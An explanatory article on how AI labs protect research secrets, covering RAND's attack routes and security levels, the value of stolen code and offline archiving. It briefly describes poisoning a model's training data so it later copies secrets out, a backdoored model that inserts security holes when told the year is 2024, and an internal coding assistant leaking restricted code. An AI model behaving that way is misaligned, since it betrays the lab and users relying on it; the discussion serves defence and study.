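# Protecting AI research secrets: offline code, restricted knowledge and the limits of both

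## What counts as a research secret at an AI lab, and who might take it?

An AI lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains large AI models and researches how to train better ones. Customers see the models but not the training programs, the records of failed experiments or the plans for the next model. A research secret is any unpublished code, method, result or plan whose disclosure would help a rival build AI. It can also be a trade secret in law, which is valuable information that outsiders do not generally know and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

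Security work at AI labs has mostly focused on the trained model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, for instance, describes the company's security controls as meant to prevent the theft of model weights. The research behind the model is harder to protect because so much of it is ideas.

### Weights, data, code, insights and plans

During training, a program adjusts a large set of numbers to improve the model's outputs. The final numbers are the model weights, which the lab stores in files that take up terabytes for the biggest models. The data is the text, images and other material that the model learns from. The code cleans the data, runs the training and serves the finished model to customers. Research plans list the next experiments and the problems the lab hopes to solve with them.

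An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Some authors say "algorithmic secret" instead, among them the essay *Lock Down the Labs*, on the Situational Awareness site. The fullest public treatment comes from RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, where Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, sort insights by the stage at which a lab uses them. One published example from each stage gives the flavour:

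- Before training, a lab must split a fixed budget of computing power between a bigger model and more training text. The "Chinchilla" result of 2022 showed that many labs were building models too large for the amount of text they fed them, and that a smaller model with more text did better on the same budget.
- After the main training, a lab can apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly.
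- When a model is running, speculative decoding makes it faster. A small model drafts several words ahead and the large model checks the draft, which takes less time than having the large model produce every word itself.

All of these are public now. A lab's current secrets are things of the same sort that nobody outside has worked out yet.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights and raw datasets from their definition of a research secret but include new methods of cleaning data. Their notes on the expert discussions also record that knowing what does not work is important, since a rival who learns that an approach failed does not have to try it.

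### Why weights can stay on a few servers and insights cannot

RAND's work on insights grew out of an earlier report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which explained why weights are easier to guard than insights. The files are huge, so a defender has a fair chance of noticing or blocking a copy as it leaves. Many people use the weights, but few need to read the whole file, and most can work through an interface that answers requests without revealing the weights. Even the second of the report's five security levels confines weights to servers and bars them from laptops. But in a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on the highest level, said that some researchers still kept weights on their own laptops.

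Suppose a researcher finds a setting that stops training runs from failing. The setting goes into the code, which colleagues copy to their own machines. The researcher also explains it in a chat channel and presents it on a slide at the next meeting, where a dozen people remember it. If the lab then wipes the code, the setting is still in the chat, on the slide and in people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an internal AI coding assistant may also leak restricted code by suggesting a fragment of it to an employee who doesn't have permission to open the file.

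A lab's plans can also be secrets that many people know. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to protect sensitive intellectual property, and shares the complete text with every full-time employee. That may be sensible for a document meant to coordinate a company, but it also means that one careless employee could expose the redacted parts.

Alongside all this sits tacit knowledge: skill and judgement that people have but have not written down, and perhaps cannot.

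A lab can respond to the spread in two broad ways. It can move material onto an isolated (or air-gapped) network, whose computers have no connection to outside networks, or into an offline archive, on media or machines that no network can reach. It can also divide its information into compartments, each open only to named people who need it for their work.

### What a thief gains

Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model almost at once, without paying to train it. RAND's 2024 report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to the report, the thief still needs the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and computing power to run the model, which the report put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief may be able to infer the architecture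 from the weights.

A stolen research insight is valuable because the thief can use it repeatedly in future models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give RLHF as an example. A rival who had obtained the method before its publication would not have gained a model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on.

The usual measure of such a gain is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If a new technique halves the computing needed for a given result, a lab's existing chips can do the work of twice as many. According to estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better algorithms multiply effective compute by about three each year, while the computing power used to train leading models grows about fivefold. Together, these increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year. A thief who takes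 the methods gets some of the algorithmic gain for free but must still pay for the computing power. If the thief has few chips, doubling their output still leaves the equivalent of a small stock.

RAND uses the Chinese company DeepSeek to illustrate how far methods can substitute for hardware. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models matched leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the computing power. The company reported $5.6 million in computing costs for V3's final training run, but that figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Good methods greatly reduced the computing power DeepSeek needed, but it still needed a lot of equipment to use them.

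Whether it is worse to lose model weights or a research insight therefore depends on who steals them. A criminal group without a large stock of training chips would do better with weights, since it would have to sell a stolen insight to someone who could use it. A well-funded lab that already trains its own models might prefer the insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that certain insights are, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model. The two thefts also overlap, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them.

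Rivals can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Anyone with a customer account can attempt it without breaking in. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information to detect Chinese competitors doing this in violation of their terms of service.

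### Six properties of an insight

Insights vary so much that a single rule for protecting them would suit few. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them by six properties. Size, access, medium and observability affect how hard an insight is to protect, while transferability and shelf life affect how much an attacker would want it.

Gradient clipping has long been public, but it makes a good test case if we imagine that a single lab had kept it secret. Training consists of repeated small corrections to the model's numbers. Occasionally the program computes a correction so large that it would wreck what the model has learned, so clipping caps the size of each correction. A company's entire training pipeline, the chain of programs that turns raw data into a finished model, is at the other extreme. RAND scores neither, so the entries for both are illustrative.

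| Property | Meaning | Gradient clipping, if secret | A whole training pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information the insight contains | One sentence, or a line or two of code | Tens of thousands of lines of code, plus settings |
| Access | How many people need it for their work | Anyone who works on the training code | Several teams, though few people know all of it |
| Medium | Where it exists | Code, a chat message, memory | Code stores, documents, settings files, the experience of the people who run it |
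| Observability | What outsiders can infer from the product | Almost nothing | A little, from the model's speed, price and quality |
| Transferability | How well it works elsewhere | Very well: most neural networks can use it | Less well: engineers built it around one company's machines |
| Shelf life | How long it stays useful before others supersede or find it | Until another lab hits the same problem and finds the same fix | Varies: some parts go stale while others last |

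The pipeline's size makes it harder to steal. It is too large to memorise, so a thief has to copy files, and monitoring software might catch that. But its size doesn't protect the individual tricks it contains. An engineer who remembers the five settings that mattered most can take a good part of the pipeline's value without copying anything.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is valuable, yet compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Thiergart makes the same point about secrets that amount to a couple of lines of code.

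### How RAND studied the routes of theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their results in July 2026, but the main evidence dates from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts contributed, ten at the workshop and ten in their own time, and the team held 45-minute interviews with eight experts. For each route of attack, the experts judged, yes or no, whether attackers of a given strength could use it and whether a defender could counter it. The team combined the answers into a five-point scale, then compared the perceived strength of attackers with that of defences to see where a proposed level of protection looked too weak or too strong.

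The panel leaned heavily towards security. Four participants worked in security engineering, four in security leadership, three on attacks through people and three on hardware. Only one is listed under AI research and one under AI safety. The group was well suited to judging how a spy would get in, but less clearly suited to judging how much a competitor could do with part of a training recipe.

The catalogue runs to 44 routes in nine categories:

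- running unauthorised code (3 routes)
- stealing or misusing credentials (3)
- breaking the access controls (2)
- going around the access controls, for example through a stray copy (2)
- attacks specific to AI systems (5)
- working through people (7)
- surveillance and unusual access to networks (9)
- physical access (9)
- suppliers (4)

Thirty-eight of the routes come from the 2024 report on weights. The other six were added mostly because a person can see, hear or repeat an insight. They are former employees, elicitation (steering a friendly conversation until the other person reveals something), surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, and poisoning an AI model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a less secure place.

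The evidence for these six varies considerably. A 2016 experiment tested the glance over the shoulder. Hired testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and captured sensitive information in 91 percent of attempts, about half of them within fifteen minutes. For the poisoned model, the evidence is a related laboratory demonstration by Anthropic, in which a model wrote sound code when told the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told it was 2024, even after standard safety training. The demonstration shows that a hidden trigger can survive such training, but it is not a case of anyone stealing a secret this way.

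Experts at the workshop repeatedly named leaks through people as the highest priority. Much of their concern was about staff who unknowingly reveal something in casual conversation or a conference talk. The experts also thought that even the weakest attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees, tricks played on staff and tampered software packages, all of which succeed mainly because of the defender's mistakes.

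Readers cannot check how strongly the panel felt about any one route, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an appendix for the full scores, but the published appendix describes compartments instead.

### Five levels of attacker, five levels of protection

RAND grades the attackers who might use these routes by operational capacity (OC), a scale it introduced in the 2024 report. Each grade has an insight security level (ISL) with the same number, which is the protection meant to withstand attackers of that grade.

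| Attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation | Aim of the matching protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with some security skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | ISL1: likely to stop amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | ISL2: likely to stop most moderate-effort or untargeted attacks |
| OC3: crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or one insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | ISL3: likely to stop syndicates or insiders |
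| OC4: standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, one year, with state support | Up to $10 million | ISL4: likely to stop most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | ISL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations |

Each protection level includes the measures in the levels below it. The first two are good ordinary company security, and the top two add isolated networks, guarded facilities and limits on staff travel. RAND gives no cost for any of them. It also uses more cautious wording at the top, replacing "likely" with a claim that someone could plausibly make.

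OC3 oddly groups a senior researcher with a grudge and a ten-person hacking crew, because defending against either takes a similar investment. For research secrets, the researcher is surely harder to defend against, since that person may already know them. A lab can also aim for different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, had earlier split RAND's levels into separate tracks for weights and algorithmic secrets.

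All of this is expert judgement. Nobody has measured how often each route leads to a theft, and a successful theft may never be discovered. A high score means that the experts thought an attack feasible, not that many labs have suffered one. RAND describes the 2024 scores as rough averages, and most of the experts behind them commented on only a minority of the routes. In the 2026 study, opinions also varied with background. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence thought them essential against a hostile state.

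The headcounts and budgets in RAND's scale also date from before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) went back to a set of hacking challenges. Their human participants had almost never solved the harder ones, even with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no real security knowledge. The targets were passive, with no defenders watching, and AI also helps defenders. Still, a lone amateur with $1,000 can now attempt attacks that RAND's scale listed only for more skilled attackers. The change is probably smaller for the human routes, which depend on winning a researcher's trust.

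The only public estimates of the labs' security levels come from outsiders, and they use the original scale for weights. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with some much lower. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts them at roughly level 3. If that is right, most labs could not reliably stop an OC4 operation, and RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred of those a year.

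## How long do research secrets keep their value, and is older code worth protecting?

If a determined state can get into most labs, it matters how much of what it finds would still be useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks while others might stay valuable for years, but they don't estimate how long any particular secret would keep its value. The available numbers come from research on how fast AI methods improve in general.

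### Measuring a method by the computing power it saves

Researchers compare two training methods by how much computing power each needs to reach the same result. If an old method needs 100 units and a new one needs 25, the new method has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 4. A lab that adopts it gets four times the effective compute from the same chips.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this idea to the whole field. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with scores on a few standard collections of text, which measure how accurately a model predicts the next word. Then they fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its size, the amount of text it trained on and its publication date. If two models matched in size and amount of text but the later one scored better, they attributed the difference to better methods.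 On this measure, the computing power needed for a fixed score halved about every eight months (the central estimate was 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3). At eight months per halving, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 in a year, or 2^(12/8), which people usually round to three.

The figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leaves out everything labs do afterwards, such as RLHF. Ho and colleagues also warn that their method can't give reliable results for short periods or single inventions. Progress is uneven. They estimate that the transformer alone had a compute-equivalent gain of about 7 (with an interval from 3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of average progress.

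### Why newer estimates disagree

Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from about 2.5 to 60 times a year. Much of the disagreement is because they measure different things.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) looks at the cost of running models instead of training them. The team used the prices that companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025 to work out what each model cost to put through a standard test. The price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, partly because chips got cheaper and partly because companies cut their profit margins. To remove the effect of margins, the team looked only at models whose weights are public, since anyone can host these and competition keeps the price close to cost. After they also divided out the falling price of hardware, the remaining fall was a factor of about three each year.

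That matches the figure from Ho and colleagues, but the match is weaker support than it looks, because a trick that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) provides a closer check. It compares models' training compute with the length of the tasks they can complete, and its estimate is about 3.5 times a year.

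The highest estimates are for catching up to a level of ability that another company has already reached. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, estimates how quickly the computing needed to do this falls. Followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs, advantages the leader lacked. For models from 2023 to 2025, the computing needed fell by a factor of 16 or 60 each year, depending on how one averages the results.

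These results are very noisy. The rates for individual levels of ability ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year. In the comments on the full post, a critic argued that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, had produced the high figures. The post's author reran the numbers without them and got 44 and 16. The critic withdrew the point but still thought the method was too sensitive to choices that shouldn't matter. Later models may also do better on tests because their makers trained for those tests. The author's overall guess was 20 times a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200.

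Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 2024 study, now puts the rate of progress well above the study's figure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho guesses that the rate is about tenfold a year once later stages of training are included, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50 times. Ho also thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better training data, and concedes that the 2024 study wrongly assumed all labs had equally good methods at any given date. Correcting for this could make the study's estimated rate much slower or faster.

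A method's gain can also depend on how much computing its user has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new designs. The transformer beat the LSTM, the leading design before it, by a factor of 8 when the target was easy and by 29 when the target was harder and needed more computing. Most other changes gave the same modest gain at every size they tested. When the team extrapolated to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, the transformer and the Chinchilla rule for dividing computing between model size and training text accounted for 88 percent of the progress they could explain (measured on a logarithmic scale). But the experiments were tiny and the extrapolation covers roughly five orders of magnitude, so the exact share is unreliable.

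*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four of the published estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. One of the four, for gains that don't depend on scale, is only about 9 percent a year.

The rates of around three times a year are probably closer than MIRI's figures to what a thief would gain from a training program alone. MIRI's figures describe how fast rivals catch up, which is what a thief is trying to do, but some of that speed comes from training on a leader's outputs, which requires no stolen code.

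### What eight-month-old code is worth to a rival

Suppose a rival's methods are 12 months behind a lab's, and the rival steals code from the lab that is 8 months old. The rival is now 8 months behind, a gain of 4 months. If methods double in efficiency every 8 months, the rival's methods become 2^(4/8), or about 1.4, times as efficient, so its chips can do the work of about 1.4 times as many.

In general, the gain is a factor of 2^((L − a)/h), where L is the rival's lag, a is the age of the code and h is the time it takes for the computing needed for a fixed result to halve, all in months. Brand-new code would give this rival a factor of 2.8, and four-month-old code a factor of 2. Once the code is as old as the lag, the rival gains nothing because it already has something as good.

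The next table applies other estimates to the same theft. The last column is illustrative arithmetic, and none of the studies measured it.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Halving time | Gain from the stolen code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 9 months | 1.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, pre-training | 2.8× | 8 months | 1.4× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, mostly pre-training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 1.5× |
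| Epoch AI, all training | 10× | 3.6 months | 2.2× |
| MIRI, catching up, lower figure | 16× | 3 months | 2.5× |
| MIRI, catching up, higher figure | 60× | 2 months | 3.9× |

Faster progress makes the eight-month-old code worth more, but it doesn't make the code keep its value for longer. In every row, code more than a year old is useless to this rival, because how long code stays useful depends only on how far behind the rival is.

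The value of a stolen archive therefore depends on how far behind the thief is. A competitor three months behind gains nothing from the eight-month-old code. A group two years behind gains a factor of 4, though it probably has fewer chips to apply that gain to. It might also get much of the same benefit from published papers and released models.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The example assumes that every lab makes the same discoveries in the same order, but real labs know different things. A rival could be three months behind on average, or even ahead, and still lack an important trick that the lab found two years ago. Old code containing that trick would be worth stealing, even if the formula implies otherwise. If the trick were as important as the transformer, the gain would be closer to 7 than to 1.4.

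Averages can also overstate the value of stolen research. Most four-month periods probably don't contain a great invention, so a thief who steals the work of one of them gets only a few small improvements. The gains from those improvements don't simply multiply, either. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the changes improved by a factor of only 7.9. A rival that already has good methods may therefore gain less from each new one than the lab's own tests suggest.

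A thief with few chips also gets less than the formula predicts if some methods give their full benefit only in very large training runs. And if Ho is right that better data explains much of the progress, stealing code alone provides only part of it. The thief might get the program that filters the text, but not the filtered text or the billions of dollars' worth of specially made training material that labs have bought.

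The formula also assumes that the thief can use the code the day it arrives.

### What old code holds besides finished methods

The discussion so far covers methods that work. A lab's old files contain much else, but little evidence about it has been published, so what follows is mostly inference from how research and software teams operate.

Records of failed experiments may be the most valuable part. Researchers need computing power to run the experiments that develop and validate new methods (Barnett, 2025), and DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out this earlier work. Small experiments aren't always enough. Epoch AI's article cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then disappoint at large scale. Suppose a lab tested twenty promising ideas in large runs and two of them worked. A rival with the finished code would get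 those two ideas, but a rival with the records could also skip the eighteen expensive runs that failed. The factor of 1.4 doesn't include that saving.

Records of failed experiments can go out of date, though. Epoch AI suggests that RLHF and reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2. A lab that tried either one in 2019 might have recorded a failure, and a thief who trusted that record a few years later would have passed over one of the most important methods in the field.

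Old code also contains settings, such as how large a correction the training program makes at each step. Ho and colleagues expect particular settings to become less useful as models grow. But the pattern across model sizes may stay useful longer, because a thief with the settings from several sizes can plot them and extend the curve to a larger one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues used a similar method in their experiments, tuning at a few sizes and fitting a smooth line.

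A stolen code history can also show errors next to their corrections, because software teams normally keep every past version of their code, along with notes on who changed what and why. In one public case, Chinchilla corrected a rule that Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the mistake to small test models, an incomplete count of the models' parameters and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Ho and colleagues estimate that the correction reduced the computing needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four. If one lab had found and fixed the error privately, its change history would have been very valuable to anyone still following the old rule.

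Old files can also be useful to a thief because they may contain passwords that still work or security holes that remain in the current version.

Finally, the history shows where the lab is heading. A rival can infer which problems the lab thinks are worth solving from half-built features, abandoned branches and a sudden burst of work on one part of the system. That could be useful even if none of the code still runs.

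Old code is therefore worth protecting, but for finished methods the last few months' work matters far more. Researchers need that recent work open all day. Older material is easier to move into an offline archive because fewer people need it.

### How quickly rivals learned secrets in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms on how quickly their technology reached competitors. On average, rivals learned of a firm's development decisions within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

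If AI labs leak at the same pace, rivals already know most year-old secrets, and the 12-month lag in the example is about right. But AI secrets might leak more slowly, because a competitor can buy a new machine and take it apart but can learn little from a chatbot about how its maker trained it. They might also leak faster, because code is much easier to take out of a building than a chemical plant is.

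Knowing how something works is also different from being able to make it. Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, describes an earlier study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. On average, legal imitation took about 70 percent of the time and about 65 percent of the cost of the original innovation. But for about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Often the innovator had know-how, gained from related products, that did not appear in any patent.

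Those ratios allow a rough estimate of the theft's value in the worked example if the thief needs time to absorb the code. If copying the four months of stolen progress took 70 percent as long as the original work, or 2.8 months, the rival would have made 2.8 months of progress in that time without the theft. Its net gain would be only 1.2 months, and the factor would fall from 1.4 to 1.1. A thief with working code should do better than a legal imitator starting from the finished product, so 1.1 is probably too low. But even a short delay would use up much of a four-month gain.

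### The argument for guarding secrets years in advance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks labs should be far more worried than this arithmetic suggests. He argued on Situational Awareness in 2024 that research secrets need the highest level of security years before weights do. Stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind them, he reasoned, would do China little good. The weights that would matter are those of a future model with human-level general ability (AGI), and nobody can steal them until that model exists. But labs are already working out how to build it, so a thief can start stealing those methods now.

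Aschenbrenner put the value of these secrets at 10 to 100 times a rival's computing power. This assumes progress of half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, close to the estimate from Ho and colleagues. At that rate, it takes two years to reach a factor of 10 and four years to reach 100. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, partly because they had stopped publishing their advances. A more specific worry was that labs were running short of new text to train on, and that whoever solved this, perhaps with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, would have an advantage that a rival could not make up for with more chips.

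How much of this remains depends on the size of the lead. If China is only six months behind, as Dean assumed in 2025, then at Aschenbrenner's rate the whole lead is worth a factor of about 1.8. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that the lead is short because the labs leak, and that better security would lengthen it. But open publication and independent discovery would also keep the lead short, so its length alone can't show whether leaks are the cause.

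Aschenbrenner also predicted that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in 2026. Part of the prediction looks right, because reinforcement learning became central to the next generation of models and a Chinese company caught up quickly. DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. But in its article, Epoch AI attributes this to fast progress in methods, helped by distillation, and doesn't cite theft as a cause. The episode shows that a new approach can spread from American to Chinese labs within months without anyone needing to steal it, though nobody can rule out a theft that left no public trace.

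The argument for early protection is strongest for ideas that open up a new way of building AI. Labs still use the transformer, which dates from 2017. A lab that kept such an idea private would need to guard it for as long as rivals lacked it, even if the file containing it was years old. Protecting ordinary improvements years in advance is much less useful, because newer ones soon replace them.

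### The AI 2027 forecast, checked against events

In April 2025, Dean wrote the most detailed public forecast of this kind of theft for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean measures how well a lab protects its secrets by how much an attacker could steal of the most useful 10 kilobytes, or a few pages of text, that the lab learned in the past month. A lab meets a given security level if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the type of attacker assigned to that level from getting more than one kilobyte of this material.

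Dean says that leaking secrets at one kilobyte a month takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing a model's weights, which would mean copying two terabytes. On those figures the ratio is about two billion. Monitoring network traffic, the main defence for weights, is nearly useless against such a small leak. But one month's secrets are worth little on average. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a month of progress adds about 9 percent to effective compute, so the danger comes from a source who keeps supplying secrets.

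Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees of the leading American company had broad access to its insights in 2024, and expected about 2,000 through 2026. Dean also assumed that a foreign power would have compromised about 0.5 percent of them at first and 1 percent in 2026, or about twenty informants at one company. The starting figure is loosely based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project, and a single historical comparison is little evidence for such a striking claim.

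In the forecast, the leading company limits access to about 200 people in 2027 and then to about 100, as AI takes over more of the research. Dean thought that even 200 closely watched people would probably include at least one spy or coerced employee. Protection against a leading state's top-priority operation would come only in 2028.

By December 2026, outsiders could check only the early part of this forecast. Its central event, China's theft of the leading American model's weights, falls in early 2027. Dean expected labs to reach the third level of protection for weights during 2026, which fits rough outside estimates of their current level. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most leading developers might already have the measures in the first two levels and could begin to put the third in place. Dean expected protection for secrets to change little through 2026,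 leaving labs unable to stop a $1 million operation, which also looks plausible. Outsiders cannot confirm how many people have access, let alone how many spies there are.

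## How are code and unreleased work taken offline, and what still gets through?

A lab can take last year's training program offline without much disruption, but to take current research offline, it also has to move the researchers, their tools and their computers.

### Moving old code into an offline archive

Suppose a lab no longer uses the program that trained last year's model but wants to keep it for reference. The steps below combine some ordinary software practices with measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list separately.

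1. List every copy. The obvious one is in the lab's main code store. Others are on laptops, in backups, on the servers that test new software, in chat attachments and in side projects that somebody started and abandoned. Drafts of papers and talks count too, since they may describe a method without containing any of its code.
2. Copy one complete version, with its history and experiment records, onto media that no network can reach. Someone should then restore it on an offline machine to check that it works, because a later step destroys the alternatives.
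3. Encrypt the archived copy and store the key somewhere else. The lab can split the key so that, say, any three of five people can unlock the archive together. No key-holder can then open it alone, and the lab can still get in after one of them leaves.
4. Delete every other copy, and replace any passwords that appear in the old files.
5. Require two people to approve each retrieval, and record it in a log on write-once media, which nobody can edit afterwards.

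Deletion is the hardest step, because removing a file from the current version of the code leaves it in the repository's history, and colleagues who downloaded the repository usually have that history too. The lab has to rewrite the history, or retire the whole repository and have everyone download a clean one.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give three options for storage devices: overwrite the data several times, destroy the device, or destroy the encryption key. Destroying the key works well for backups. If the lab encrypted each year's backups with a separate key, it can make a whole year's backups unreadable at once, wherever the files are. But any copy that someone has already decrypted and saved elsewhere stays readable.

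The lab also can't archive code that it still uses. This year's training program probably contains a good deal of last year's, so the lab can archive only dropped features, failed experiments, earlier settings and the record of changes. These are much of what makes old files worth stealing. Engineers often search the record of changes to find out when a bug first appeared, and now they would have to ask for it.

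Each retrieval creates a new copy, so the safest way to use the archive is to read it on an offline machine and take away only the answer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that, at ISL4, any working copy a researcher needs should expire automatically after a set time or when the project ends.

The two-person rule has a precedent at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which began requiring two authorised people to sign off decisions about sensitive data after Edward Snowden's leaks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The rule stops a lone insider, but it's weaker against two people working together or a colleague who approves every request out of habit. If researchers ask for the same archive every week, the lab has probably archived it too soon.

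### Why forgotten copies defeat the archive

A thief needs only one copy and can take whichever is least protected. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues link breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport to extra copies of sensitive data that were less protected than the main copy. None of these organizations was an AI lab, but AI researchers also make extra copies all the time.

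Deleting every copy outside the archive takes a very thorough search. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 60 such copies and the lab has a 95 percent chance of finding and deleting each one. On average three copies survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95^60, or about 5 percent. If the lab's chance with each copy rises to 99 percent, its chance of deleting all 60 is still only 55 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of deleting them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.9 percent per copy.

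This assumes that each copy has an independent chance of being missed. In practice, labs miss copies in batches. If a lab forgets an old backup server, for example, it misses every copy on it.

Even an incomplete clean-up offers some protection, because a criminal who breaks into one laptop will probably no longer find the code there. A state-backed team that can search the network for months has a much better chance of finding one of the three remaining copies, and it may have taken a copy before the clean-up began.

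It's easier to prevent copies than to hunt for them later. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend giving each file a sensitivity label, so that the computer's software refuses to save it to an unapproved folder or cloud service. They also recommend banning USB drives and similar media, with a few monitored exceptions. A lab that has worked this way for a year should have far fewer than 60 copies to find.

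### Why current research has to move as a whole

Even a single experiment uses several systems. A researcher edits the training program on a laptop, often with help from an AI coding assistant. The experiment then runs on the training cluster, a large group of linked computers, and a dashboard displays the results.

If the lab isolates only its code store, the idea is still on all the other systems. If it isolates only the cluster, people still write the code on connected laptops. If it isolates the cluster and all the tools but lets staff log in from home, the network isn't isolated, because the login connects it to the outside.

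The most detailed public design for moving everything offline is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the industry task force that Thiergart co-leads. It sets out draft requirements for the fifth and highest level of RAND's original scale. The requirements put development, training and the lab's internal use of its models on one network with no outside connections. The most capable models' weights sit in "weight enclaves", smaller networks with stricter rules inside the larger one. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody can program interactively inside it.

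Most research code would be outside the enclaves but inside the isolated network. Researchers could try out new programs there without a full review, as long as the programs ran on machines with limited privileges. AI models that write and run their own experiments could do the same, which matters because the proposal is mainly meant for a lab close to fully automating AI research.

The network can cover several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Each link between sites runs through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even this would hold against a leading state over long distances. They don't allow network links between enclaves. Anything too big for an enclave's limited connection has to travel on encrypted physical media, which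 may make it infeasible to train one model across several data centres.

A lab that sells its models can't keep everything offline, because customers reach the models over the internet. The code that serves them has to run on connected machines, along with any secret techniques that make it fast. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report on model weights, told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract sensitive information from it. Isolation therefore suits training methods and future plans better than methods for running models cheaply.

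### How software and results cross the boundary

An isolated lab still needs new software, research papers, training text and security fixes. In the design from Thiergart and colleagues, all incoming data first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen the data and quarantine anything suspicious, and people review all or a sample of what is quarantined. Only data that passes the screening enters the internal systems.

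The main danger here is material designed to corrupt a model or the code it writes. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers. They suggest recording which version of the screening tools checked each item, so that the lab can recheck old items when the tools improve.

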